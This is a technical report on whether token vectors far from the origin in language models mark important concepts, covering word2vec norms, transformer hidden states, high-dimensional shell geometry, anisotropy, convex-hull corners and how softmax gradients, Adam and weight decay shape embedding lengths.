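# Embedding Norm and Meaning: Do Token Vectors Far from the Origin Encode Important Concepts?

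## The claim and the vectors it could be about

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a symbol. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers learned in training. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and some tokens' points lie much farther than others from the origin, where all coordinates are zero. This report examines the claim that a vector far from the origin marks a distinct, important concept.

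The idea has a respectable history and some good evidence in its original setting. But transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, contain several kinds of vector, and distance from the origin means something different for each.

### Where the idea comes from

Word2vec, a small neural network that Tomas Mikolov and collaborators introduced in 2013, learns one vector per word by predicting words from their neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, and most people who used the vectors compared their directions and ignored their lengths. In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, Schakel and Wilson (2015) proposed that a vector's length, considered together with the word's frequency, measures how significant the word is in a body of text.

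The training text was the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 papers in theoretical high-energy physics. During training, each occurrence of a word moves its vector a little towards the current context. If the word always appears in similar contexts, the moves add up and the vector grows. If its contexts vary widely, the moves conflict and partly cancel. So "the", with 257,866 occurrences, has a vector of length 1.49, while "june", with 73, has one of length 5.95. The other months resemble "june", except for "may", which is by far the most frequent of the twelve, at 2,229 occurrences, and has the shortest vector, at 2.23, because in these abstracts it is mostly an auxiliary verb.

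The ranking is odd, though, as a list of important concepts. The three longest vectors in the corpus belong to "school", "june" and "conference", which come from notes about where authors presented their papers. The vectors for "quantum" and "string" are shorter, at 2.14 and 2.33, even though the corpus is largely about quantum theory and strings. Schakel and Wilson wrote that long vectors "refer to a distinctive context", which is a narrower claim than the slogan that grew out of it, and they compared words of similar frequency. In a follow-up the same year, *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) planted artificial words in Wikipedia text and found that frequency changes a vector's length even when the contexts stay the same.

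The idea also comes from averaging word vectors, a simple way to represent a sentence, because longer vectors have more influence on the average. For this reason, *Word Rotator's Distance* (Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2020) treats a word vector's length as the word's weight in the sentence and its direction as the word's meaning. Its measure of sentence similarity kept the two separate and, combined with a step that first adjusts the word vectors, beat strong baselines on several datasets. By the time *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) appeared, half a dozen papers could fairly be summarized as treating length as importance and direction as meaning. That paper added a link between squared length and information gain, which is how far seeing a word shifts the expected distribution of the words around it.

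Later papers apply the claim to the internal vectors of large language models. *ObfusQAte* (2025), a paper on questions with deliberately obscured wording, uses the length of these vectors as a proxy for "semantic richness". *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats length as a measure of how intensely the model is reasoning.

### Length, direction and where to measure from

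The *norm* of a vector is its Euclidean length, or distance from the origin, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It also equals the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives this cosine, called the *cosine similarity*. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and it ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The *centroid* of a set of vectors is their mean.

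Four vectors in the plane show how these quantities come apart. Their centroid is (4, 3).

| Vector | Coordinates | Norm | Cosine with B | Distance from B | Distance from centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5.39 |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| C | (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 7.07 | 6 |
| D | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

A is exactly twice B, so the two point in the same direction and differ only in length, yet B's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is D. Squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared difference between the norms and a term that grows with the angle, so a large difference in length can outweigh a perfect match in direction. In the word2vec vectors that Yokoi and colleagues examined, for example, "noodle" is closer in angle to "pho", a Vietnamese noodle dish, than to "snack", but closer in Euclidean distance to "snack".

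Anyone who calls a vector an outlier has to say what it is far from. A is the farthest from the origin, with twice the norm of B or C. C is the farthest from the centroid because it points in a different direction, although its norm is no greater than B's. The choice of reference point matters in trained models because the centroid usually isn't at the origin. In the physics corpus, the mean vector of the whole vocabulary had a norm of 1.37, only slightly less than the 1.49 of the vector for "the".

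The table also illustrates the point about sums. A + C is (10, 5), which lies 27 degrees from A and 63 degrees from C. The sum is closer in direction to A because A is longer.

### One token through a transformer

Suppose each word in "The conference opens in June" is one token. The model has a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The row for "June" is its *input embedding*, and it is the same whether "June" means the month or a person.

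That vector starts the *residual stream*, a running sum that the model keeps at each position in the text. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) sets out the standard scheme: each layer takes a normalised copy of the stream, computes an update from it, and adds the update back. In symbols, with *h* for the stream and *F* for what the layer computes,

*h*(new) = *h*(old) + *F*(Norm(*h*(old))).

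Part of each update comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Halfway through the model, the hidden state at "June" reflects the word itself along with the conference, the opening, and whatever helps predict the next word.

Norm is a *normalisation layer*. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then applies learned scaling factors. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first. Without the scaling factors, RMSNorm turns both A and B from the table into (0.85, 1.13), so a layer that receives only the normalised copy gets the same input for both. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) states that in models built like this, the forward computation depends on the direction of a hidden state far more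 than on its scale.

The sum keeps its length, however, so a vector's length affects how far an addition turns it. Adding C turns A by 27 degrees and the shorter B by 45. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in real networks, where an update that greatly changes the direction of a short residual vector barely changes that of a long one. A long hidden state is harder to change, but that does not obviously make it more important.

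After the last layer, the model normalises once more and takes the dot product of the result with each of a second set of vectors, the *output embeddings*, again one per token. These dot products are scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The output embedding of "June" therefore matters at the position of "in", where the model predicts the next token, while the input embedding of "June" matters only once "June" is part of the text.

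Some models use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, which is called *weight tying*. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that tie and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among those that do not. In the Qwen3 family, only the smaller models tie. They also compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found that the tied version's shared matrix was more similar to the untied version's output matrix (average cosine 0.72 after a linear alignment) than to its input matrix (0.53). So a claim about a token's "embedding" in a tied model is mostly a claim about its output embedding.

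The claim could also be about *latent tokens*. A model that reasons step by step ordinarily writes each step out as text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, in which the model instead feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input embedding. A vector used this way is a latent token, and it need not match any word in the vocabulary.

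### "Far from the origin", four times over

An input embedding counts as far from the origin only relative to the other rows of a fixed table, and sometimes the rows have similar norms. Lopardo and colleagues found that in an untied OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps, the input norms were bunched between about 0.8 and 1.0, close to their initial values. The same model's output norms had spread out and varied with token frequency.

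An output embedding's length directly affects the token's score, because no normalisation layer comes between them. Doubling the vector doubles the score, which makes the token more likely when the hidden state points the same way as the vector and less likely when it points the other way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the longer output embeddings in GPT-2 tend to belong to tokens the model is unlikely to produce whatever the prompt. GPT-2 ties its weights, so these are also its input embeddings.

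Hidden states have much larger norms than input embeddings. Shin (2026), in *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, measured the vector at the last token of each prompt in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the embedding layer, every norm was below 1.11. In one of the models, the median was 40.8 by the 7th layer and 547.3 by the 28th. Norms grow because every layer adds to the residual stream, which is never itself normalised, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. A norm of 40 would be normal at the 7th layer of that model but tiny at the 28th, so comparing norms makes sense only within a layer.

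Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, across layers, between the norm of the hidden state and the activity of internal features that they link to reasoning. But the norm grows with depth, so it will correlate with any quantity that is concentrated in late layers. Their comparisons at a fixed layer are more persuasive. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, for instance, hidden states had consistently larger norms when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

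A latent token is a hidden state used as an input embedding, so it is unclear whether its norm should be compared with those of hidden states or token embeddings. In Coconut, the vector has already been through the final normalisation layer, which Hao and colleagues note keeps it from being too large. Even at a moderate size, it may not resemble a token embedding. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) plotted the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct against its token embeddings and found two clearly separate clouds, with different means and variances. A latent token may therefore look extreme compared with the token embeddings merely because it is a hidden state.

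A latent token's norm also depends on how the token is built. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (Liu, Min and Cheng, 2026) blends the hidden state with an average of the vocabulary's input embeddings, weighted by the model's probability for each token. That average alone cannot have a larger norm than the longest embedding in it. If a latent token of this type stays close to the origin, the formula explains it, regardless of the content of the "thought".

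### What "important" and "distinct" could mean

"Important" is no more settled than "far". At least four meanings are in circulation:

- frequent in use, which a count of the training text settles
- informative about context, so that seeing the token changes what one expects nearby
- causally influential, so that altering or removing the vector changes the model's output
- meaningful to a human as a concept

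Frequent words are often less informative than rare ones. Oyama and colleagues computed the information gain of the words in a 17-million-word corpus. "The" and "in" had the lowest, at 0.04. "Rajonas", the Lithuanian word for a district, had the highest, at 11.31, and the lemming genus "dicrostonyx" was not far behind. Seeing either of these rare words tells you a lot about the text around it, but few readers would list them as key concepts. By contrast, "quantum" is a central concept in the physics abstracts, but it occurs often and has a short vector.

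Showing that a vector has causal influence requires an experiment. When Zhang and colleagues suppressed high-norm tokens in the layers they associate with reasoning, performance fell more than when they suppressed random tokens, which is evidence that those vectors matter to the output. Yet the tokens that stood out in late layers included "if" and "but", which are common words and hardly concepts. Conversely, content that a human can recognise may have no influence. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a small Coconut model to follow links through a graph. They could read plausible search steps out of its latent tokens, but deleting those tokens lowered accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%.

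Whether a vector is "distinct", or unlike the other vectors, depends on where the others are, so a large norm alone doesn't make it distinct. In the table above, A has the largest norm but shares its direction with B, while C has half A's norm and a direction no other vector shares. *SIM-CoT* (2025), a paper on training latent tokens more stably, reports a failed run in which five latent tokens moved far from the centre of the vocabulary and became nearly identical. Their average distance from the centre rose to 39.39, compared with 29.80 under the paper's own method, while their average distance from one another fell to 4.21.

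## What distance from the origin measures in a high-dimensional space

Vectors as far from the origin and as similar to each other as those five latent tokens would look very unusual in a plane. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector's length need not match how distinct it is from other vectors, and this is true even of random points.

### Thin shells

Suppose a vector has *n* coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is the sum of the *n* squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of *n* and a standard deviation of √(2*n*). The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so the length varies less, relative to its mean, as *n* increases. With two coordinates, the standard deviation of the length is about half its mean. With 4,096, the squared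 length is 4,096 give or take 91. The length is therefore 64 give or take 0.7, or about 1%, so nearly all such vectors lie in a thin shell around the origin.

A high-dimensional ball has almost none of its volume near its center. The volume of an *n*-dimensional ball grows with the *n*th power of its radius, so in 4,096 dimensions, shrinking the radius by 1% leaves about a billionth of a billionth of the volume.

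Nor does the shell depend on measuring from the origin. For any fixed point *a*, the squared distance from a random point *x* is

‖*x* − *a*‖² = ‖*x*‖² − 2 *a*·*x* + ‖*a*‖².

The dot product averages zero, so the mean squared distance to *a* is *n* + ‖*a*‖². The distances again fall in a narrow band, with a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1 however far *a* is from the origin. The points therefore lie in a thin shell around any fixed point, not only around the origin.

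### GPT-J's two shells

These bands are easy to misread. In *Mapping the semantic void*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mwatkins (2023) measured the 50,257 token embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The norms lay in a tight band around 2. The centroid was 1.718 from the origin, and the tokens' distances from the centroid lay in a second tight band, with a mean of 1.003. mwatkins concluded that the tokens lie where two shells intersect, one centred on the origin and one on the centroid, and drew this region in three dimensions as roughly a doughnut. The rest of the post, in which mwatkins asks GPT-J to define artificial vectors at various distances from the centroid, builds on this picture.

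The commenter leogao replied that the drawing conveyed "actively incorrect spatial intuitions" and posted a simulation of 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions. Each coordinate was a standard normal draw plus 3. The mean square of a coordinate is 3² + 1 = 10, so the squared norm averages 10,000 and the norms cluster near 100. Subtracting the centroid removes the 3s and leaves a mean square of 1 per coordinate, so the distances to the centroid cluster near √1,000, or about 32. The histograms of distance from the origin and from the centroid are therefore narrow and far apart, although the points form a single Gaussian cloud.

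mwatkins asked whether the histograms didn't still prove that there were two shells. Carl Feynman, another commenter, answered that there were infinitely many, since any reference point would give one. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that the doughnut was wrong as well, because two spheres in 4,096 dimensions meet in another sphere with one dimension fewer. mwatkins conceded that the bands were a general feature of Gaussian distributions in high dimensions, unrelated to GPT-J's training, and added a note to the post that there was nothing particularly special about the origin.

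The concession is right about the shells, but random vectors do not explain two features of the measurements. The first is the position of the centroid. leogao set the offset of 3 by hand, and the commenter gwern asked why the cloud would not be centred on the origin. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had also explained the shells as a property of random vectors, called the size of the mean unexpected. The average of 50,257 independent random vectors of length 2 would have a length of about 0.009, but GPT-J's centroid is nearly 200 times as far from the origin.

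The other is the thickness of the inner shell. If the coordinates were independent and normal, practically every token would lie between 0.95 and 1.05 from the centroid. In GPT-J, the distances run from 0.06 to 1.3, and about 1,500 tokens fall outside even the range from 0.9 to 1.1. Training either affected those tokens differently from the rest or failed to affect them, and their norms barely reflect this.

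### The part of the norm that all tokens share

Write each embedding as the centroid plus a deviation, *x* = *c* + *d*. Its squared norm is

‖*x*‖² = ‖*c*‖² + 2 *c*·*d* + ‖*d*‖².

The deviations add up to zero by the definition of the centroid, so the middle term vanishes on averaging over the whole set:

mean squared norm = squared length of the centroid + mean squared distance from the centroid.

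This holds exactly for any finite set of vectors. For the four vectors in the earlier table it gives 42 = 25 + 17, and for leogao's simulation it gives about 10,000 = 9,000 + 1,000. In GPT-J, 1.718² + 1.003² = 2.95 + 1.01 = 3.96, whose square root is 1.99, which matches the norms of about 2. So a component that every token shares accounts for about three quarters of a typical token's squared norm.

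mwatkins also sampled 10 million pairs of tokens. The distances between them ranged from 0.043 to 1.752, with a mean of 1.419, and they bunched so narrowly around that mean that there seemed to be "a kind of repulsion" between tokens. No repulsion is needed. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine that typically differs from 0 by about 0.016. Two deviations of length 1.003 at a right angle end √2 × 1.003 = 1.418 apart.

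The average alone is weak evidence that most pairs are nearly orthogonal, because in any large set, whatever its shape, the mean squared distance between pairs is about twice the mean squared distance from the centroid. The narrow spread around the average shows that most individual pairs are nearly orthogonal, but only when measured from the centroid. Measured from the origin, the same pairs have an average cosine of about 0.75, an angle of roughly 42 degrees.

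For a single token, the middle term in the first formula matters, and it depends only on the centroid's direction, one of 4,096. Two tokens equally far from the centroid can therefore have different norms. If both are exactly 1 away from GPT-J's centroid, but one is displaced by 0.2 along the centroid's direction and the other by 0.2 against it, their norms are 2.15 and 1.81. That difference covers most of the range mwatkins observed, 1.74 to 2.24.

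Adding one constant vector *b* to every embedding leaves all pairwise distances unchanged, because (*x* + *b*) − (*y* + *b*) = *x* − *y*. Every token keeps its nearest neighbours, but the norms change. Adding (0, −8) to the four vectors in the table cuts A's norm from 10 to 6 and raises C's from 5 to 11.7, so C replaces A as the longest. Since norms can change this much while the distances between tokens stay fixed, a token's norm cannot measure how distinct it is from the others.

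Shifting all the output embeddings by the same vector doesn't change the predictions either, because it adds the same amount to every token's score and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Shifting the input embeddings would change what the network computes, so their offset may well be useful. But every token shares that offset, so it doesn't distinguish "June" from "the".

### Anisotropy

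A set of vectors is *anisotropic* if they point in some directions more than others. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between random pairs, which is close to 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions. In transformers it is often well above 0. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard picture, in which the vectors lie in a narrow cone and even unrelated content has a high cosine similarity.

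The cone appears partly because directions are measured from the origin. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Gao and colleagues described anisotropy as a cone in 2019, but Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that the embeddings spread almost evenly around their centre. Most of the anisotropy was a common shift away from the origin, which later work traces to the training of the output embeddings. If the norms in a set are similar, the average cosine roughly equals the fraction of the squared norm that comes from this shift, which is why both are about 0.75 in GPT-J.

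The average cosine between input embeddings is very different in other models. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, computed it for 13 older models and found values from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. Luisto tentatively suggests that models represent any two tokens as fairly similar. In a comment on the GPT-J post, DaemonicSigil proposed a related idea, that the centroid shifts towards regions where a language has many words the model hardly needs to distinguish, such as a hundred words for snow.

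Both ideas may be partly true, but neither easily explains why GPT-2's average cosine is only 0.27 when it has the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-J. If the shared component mainly reflected similarities among words, two models with the same vocabulary should have more similar average cosines.

Luisto's figures also show that raw norms mean little when compared across models. The average norm is 3.96 in GPT-2 and 522 in T5-small. T5-small's embeddings are about 130 times as far from the origin, but they are less aligned with one another than GPT-2's, with an average cosine of 0.06.

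The length of the centroid is no more informative on its own. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports a length of 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 2.18 for the small model SmolLM2-135M and at most 0.35 for four others, and interprets this as exceptional anisotropy. But GPT-OSS has an average cosine of 0.05, while SmolLM2 has 0.45. Both GPT-OSS figures can be correct only if its embeddings typically have a length of around 100, so the part they share is small compared with the rest.

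Models built to represent whole sentences can be even more lopsided. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) feeds such models each vocabulary token as if it were a sentence and finds average cosines from 0.26 to 0.85.

Hidden states have the same kind of offset. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the hidden states of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens over all its occurrences in a large sample of web text. The table lists some of their results alongside the other cases. The last column gives the squared length of the centroid as a share of the approximate mean squared norm.

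| Set of vectors | Length of centroid | Mean distance from centroid | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| leogao's simulation | 94.9 | 31.6 | 90% |
| GPT-J, token embeddings | 1.718 | 1.003 | 75% |
| GPT-2, token averages, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 60% |
| GPT-2, token averages, last layer | 379.1 | 114.8 | 92% |
| Gemma-2, token averages, input | 25.5 | 78.3 | 10% |
| Gemma-2, token averages, last layer | 424.3 | 280.6 | 70% |

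Over GPT-2's last two layers, the centroid's distance from the origin grows from 99 to 379, while the average distance from the centroid grows only from 68 to 115. Most of this growth in norm does not separate tokens from one another. Averaging over occurrences hides differences between contexts, so individual hidden states are more scattered than these figures suggest. Still, the offset is large enough that it would dominate every similarity, so Adler and colleagues subtract the centroid before computing any.

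BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, has 994 unused vocabulary entries whose vectors are nearly identical because they consist almost entirely of a shared offset. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) reports that their average norm is 1.161 and that the component they share has a norm of 1.154. Removing that component leaves vectors only 0.125 long. Judged by norm alone, these tokens would look slightly short but unremarkable, since Luisto gives an average norm of 1.40 for the whole vocabulary of BERT-base.

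Researchers at first treated anisotropy as a defect because it distorts cosine comparisons. Bernas and colleagues cite more recent researchers who doubt this. They argue that some measures of anisotropy are unreliable, that perfectly even spacing does not always suit clustered data, and that a few dominant directions may help models generalise. Even if anisotropy is useful, a component that all tokens share cannot distinguish one token from another.

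### Concepts as corners

One version of the claim does not depend on the choice of origin. Perhaps the corners of the set of vectors are the concepts, and every other vector is a mixture of them. A mixture is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The *convex hull* of a set is the region filled by all mixtures of its members, and its *extreme points*, or corners, are the members that are not mixtures of the others. This is a much better claim than the one about norms, because a corner is distinct in a definite sense and stays a corner when the whole set shifts.

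Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose something close to it for DINOv2, a model that turns each small patch of an image into a vector. They first extracted a dictionary of 32,000 concepts, assuming, as is usual, that concepts are nearly orthogonal directions. The dictionary only partly fitted that assumption, so they suggested a different geometry, in which a patch's vector is the sum of several mixtures, each made from its own group of landmarks. A patch of rabbit might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. Each concept then corresponds to one landmark, which is a corner of its group's region, or to a few landmarks close together.

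The architecture makes this plausible because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the model sums the outputs of several heads. On ImageNet photographs, mixtures of about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patch vectors at least as well as the concept dictionary did. Fel and colleagues call the idea a working hypothesis and describe their evidence as compatible with it. The hypothesis concerns a vision model, but they also cite earlier work that finds convex structure in language models.

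Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not support finding concepts by looking for long vectors. A concept's strength depends on how close the vector is to the concept's landmark. Pushing the vector past the landmark does not strengthen the concept, and takes the vector out of the region where real data lie. The landmarks are also corners of the separate groups, not of the whole cloud. A corner of the whole cloud is a sum of landmarks, one from each group, so the most extreme patch vectors would be pure combinations such as rabbit plus brown plus fluffy. Fel and colleagues also prove that the final vectors do not generally determine the groups, because different groups can produce the same cloud. For instance, a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but also of two shorter horizontal segments and a vertical one.

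The longest vector in a set is always a corner, because a mixture of different vectors is always shorter than the longest of them. But a corner can also have a small norm. In the earlier table, D has the smallest norm of the four vectors and is the closest to the centroid, yet it is still a corner because no mixture of A, B and C can produce it. When all the vectors lie to one side of the origin, as GPT-J's do, the corners that face the origin can have some of the smallest norms in the vocabulary.

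The bigger difficulty is that in high dimensions almost every point in a cloud can be a corner. Donoho and Tanner, in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that when the number of dimensions *d* is fixed, the number of corners in a cloud of *N* normally distributed points grows only like (log *N*) to the power (*d* − 1)/2, so nearly all the points end up inside as *N* increases. When the number of dimensions is large as well, every point can be a corner. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) finds that points spread uniformly through a high-dimensional ball are also all corners, with a probability close to 1, unless the sample is enormous.

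Real vocabularies behave the same way. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for tokens that a model can never rank first. A token can never rank first if its output embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, because its score is then the same weighted average of their scores, and at least one of them scores as high or higher. They found no such tokens in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare or garbled entries. They expect about 30 dimensions to be enough for each of 10,000 random vectors to be able to rank first, and GPT-2's smallest version has 768.

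GPT-2's output layer uses only dot products, so this result means that all 50,257 of its tokens are corners, including "the" and strings of junk. Each corner reaches farther in some direction than every other point. Adding a long enough vector in that direction to all the embeddings would therefore give that token the largest norm, without changing the distances between tokens.

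## How training and word frequency set the length of an embedding

An embedding starts as a short random vector, and many thousands of small training updates produce its final length. The token's frequency in the training text affects those updates in several ways, some of which lengthen the vectors of frequent tokens and others the vectors of rare ones. As a result, papers differ on which tokens end up farther from the origin.

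### How the softmax moves an output embedding

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of coming next. The *loss*, which training tries to reduce, is −log *p*ₜ, where *t* is the token that actually comes next. With *e*ᵢ for the output embedding of token *i* and *h* for the final hidden state, the token's score is *e*ᵢ·*h*. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the loss is

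*L* = −*e*ₜ·*h* + log Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ·*h*).

The *gradient* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Differentiating the second term with respect to *e*ᵢ gives *p*ᵢ*h*. The first term contributes −*h* if *i* is the correct token and nothing otherwise. So

gradient for *e*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ − 1) *h* if token *i* is correct, and *p*ᵢ *h* if it is not.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the *learning rate*, from each embedding. This moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state *h* and every other embedding away from it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and gives probabilities of 0.6 to "June", 0.3 to "July" and 0.1 to "the". If "June" comes next, the embeddings of "June", "July" and "the" move by 0.4*h*, −0.3*h* and −0.1*h*, each multiplied by the learning rate. The moves always add up to zero because the probabilities add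 up to 1.

The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every position updates every row of the output matrix, including the rows of tokens that never occur. At the start of training, each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 gets a probability of about 1 in 50,000. If a token makes up 1 in 10 million tokens of the text, the updates that push its row away from hidden states then outweigh those that pull it toward them by about 200 to 1. The pushes come from every kind of context, so together they move the row away from the average hidden state.

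The training updates to a token's vector get smaller as the model learns that the token is rare. If the token occurs in the training data, the updates balance out once the model predicts it about as often as it appears, and in the same contexts. If it never occurs, they keep moving the vector the same way, by smaller and smaller amounts.

The push on rare tokens also affects the rest of the vocabulary. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) studied the narrow cone that embeddings form, which researchers then regarded as a defect. Freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training reduced the problem for the whole vocabulary. The paper traced most of the problem to the part of the gradient that pushes rare tokens away from other tokens' contexts.

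### Adam and the shifted centroid

Since the updates to the output embeddings add up to zero, plain gradient descent should leave their centroid where it started, close to the origin. In many trained models, however, the centroid ends up far from the origin. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces this shift to Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models.

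Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients still change by a useful amount. In the three-token example, if this is the first step of training, each average consists of a single gradient, and dividing leaves only the sign. "June" moves one full step towards the hidden state, while "July" and "the" each move one full step away. The moves no longer cancel, so the centroid shifts. With 50,000 tokens and a single training position, one embedding would move towards the hidden state and 49,999 would move away.

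Real batches contain many positions, and the running averages soon smooth out this extreme case, but the imbalance remains. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the average squared gradient of each embedding and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, dividing by the square root of this average therefore magnifies its gradients 100 times more. As a result, the pushes on rare tokens, which had balanced the pulls on frequent ones, now outweigh them.

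Coupled Adam, a version of Adam designed to test this explanation, replaces each token's average squared gradient with the mean over the whole vocabulary, which restores the cancellation. All the models tested had tied weights. In one with 125 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the change cut the centroid's distance from the origin from 2.14 to 0.11, or from 82% of the average embedding norm to 3%. The correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57, and the test loss fell from 3.03 to 2.97. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, the distance fell only from 0.96 to 0.49, and the loss hardly changed. The two largest models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam when trained on a quarter as much data.

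A model can do without most of the shared offset with little or no loss in performance, which makes it hard to argue that the offset stores something important about the words. The remaining shift might arise because a tied matrix also supplies the input embeddings. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect this but did not test it. Their argument doesn't apply to a separate input matrix, because its gradients need not add up to zero.

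### Input embeddings move only when their token appears

When a token is absent from a text, its input row has no effect on the loss, so the row's gradient is exactly zero. *Ember* (Shah, 2026), a paper on a memory-saving optimiser for embedding tables, shows that a row's average gradient over a batch of text is the token's frequency multiplied by the average gradient per occurrence. Shah measured a correlation of 0.976 between token frequency and the size of the rows' squared gradients.

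Under plain gradient descent, the embeddings of rare tokens would hardly move. Adam makes up much of the difference between rare and frequent tokens. In the Coupled Adam experiments, Adam's running averages keep 90% and 95% of their old value at each step. With those settings, if a token appears once after hundreds of batches without it, its embedding keeps moving for a few dozen steps afterward. Each coordinate moves a total of nearly six times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. A frequent token receives new gradients at every step, but they often point in a different direction from the previous ones.

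*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that each occurrence of a rare word changes its vector more than each occurrence of a frequent word does. Frequent words' vectors still settle sooner because those words occur much more often, and the vectors of the 100 most frequent words settle noticeably sooner than those of the next 100. At the end of training, rare words' vectors still resemble their random starting points more than frequent words' vectors do. Part of what distinguishes a rare token's input embedding from the others is therefore noise from its random initialization.

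### Initialisation and weight decay

If a token never appears in training, only *weight decay* can change its input embedding. This rule shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. In the usual version, each step multiplies them by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, the factor is 0.99999. After 100,000 steps, an unseen embedding has

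0.99999^100,000 ≈ *e*⁻¹ ≈ 37%

of its starting length, and it still points in its original direction.

How much an unseen embedding shrinks depends on the learning rate schedule, the form of the decay rule, and whether the rule applies to embeddings. Learning rates usually fall during training. If the rate follows a cosine curve from 0.0001 down to a tenth of that, it averages 55% of its peak, and the unseen embedding keeps about 58% of its length. Some versions of the rule leave out the learning rate. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* uses one in which every step removes 0.01% of each parameter. Over 100,000 steps, that would shrink an unseen input embedding to less than 0.005% of its starting length. Some training runs don't apply decay to embeddings. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk exempted them, as did Shah in the main experiments, so an unseen input embedding would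 have kept its full initial length.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured the embeddings of four open models with separate input and output matrices. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 rows that belong to no token and exist only to round up the size of the table. Their median input norm is 0.228, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the medians are 0.019 and 1.60. In both models, a very short input vector reliably means that the token never appeared in training. But because the developers set up the tables differently, ordinary tokens are typically about 4 times as long as unused rows in Qwen3.8-27B and over 80 times as long in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

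MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved tokens that training never used. Their input embeddings are exactly zero, but their output embeddings are all the same vector, with a norm of 0.385. The gradient formula could produce this result. If unseen tokens start with identical output embeddings, they receive the same scores, probabilities and gradient updates, so they stay identical as they move away from the origin. The developers may also have copied one vector into all 478 rows. Either way, these vectors have substantial length but contain no information that distinguishes one token from another.

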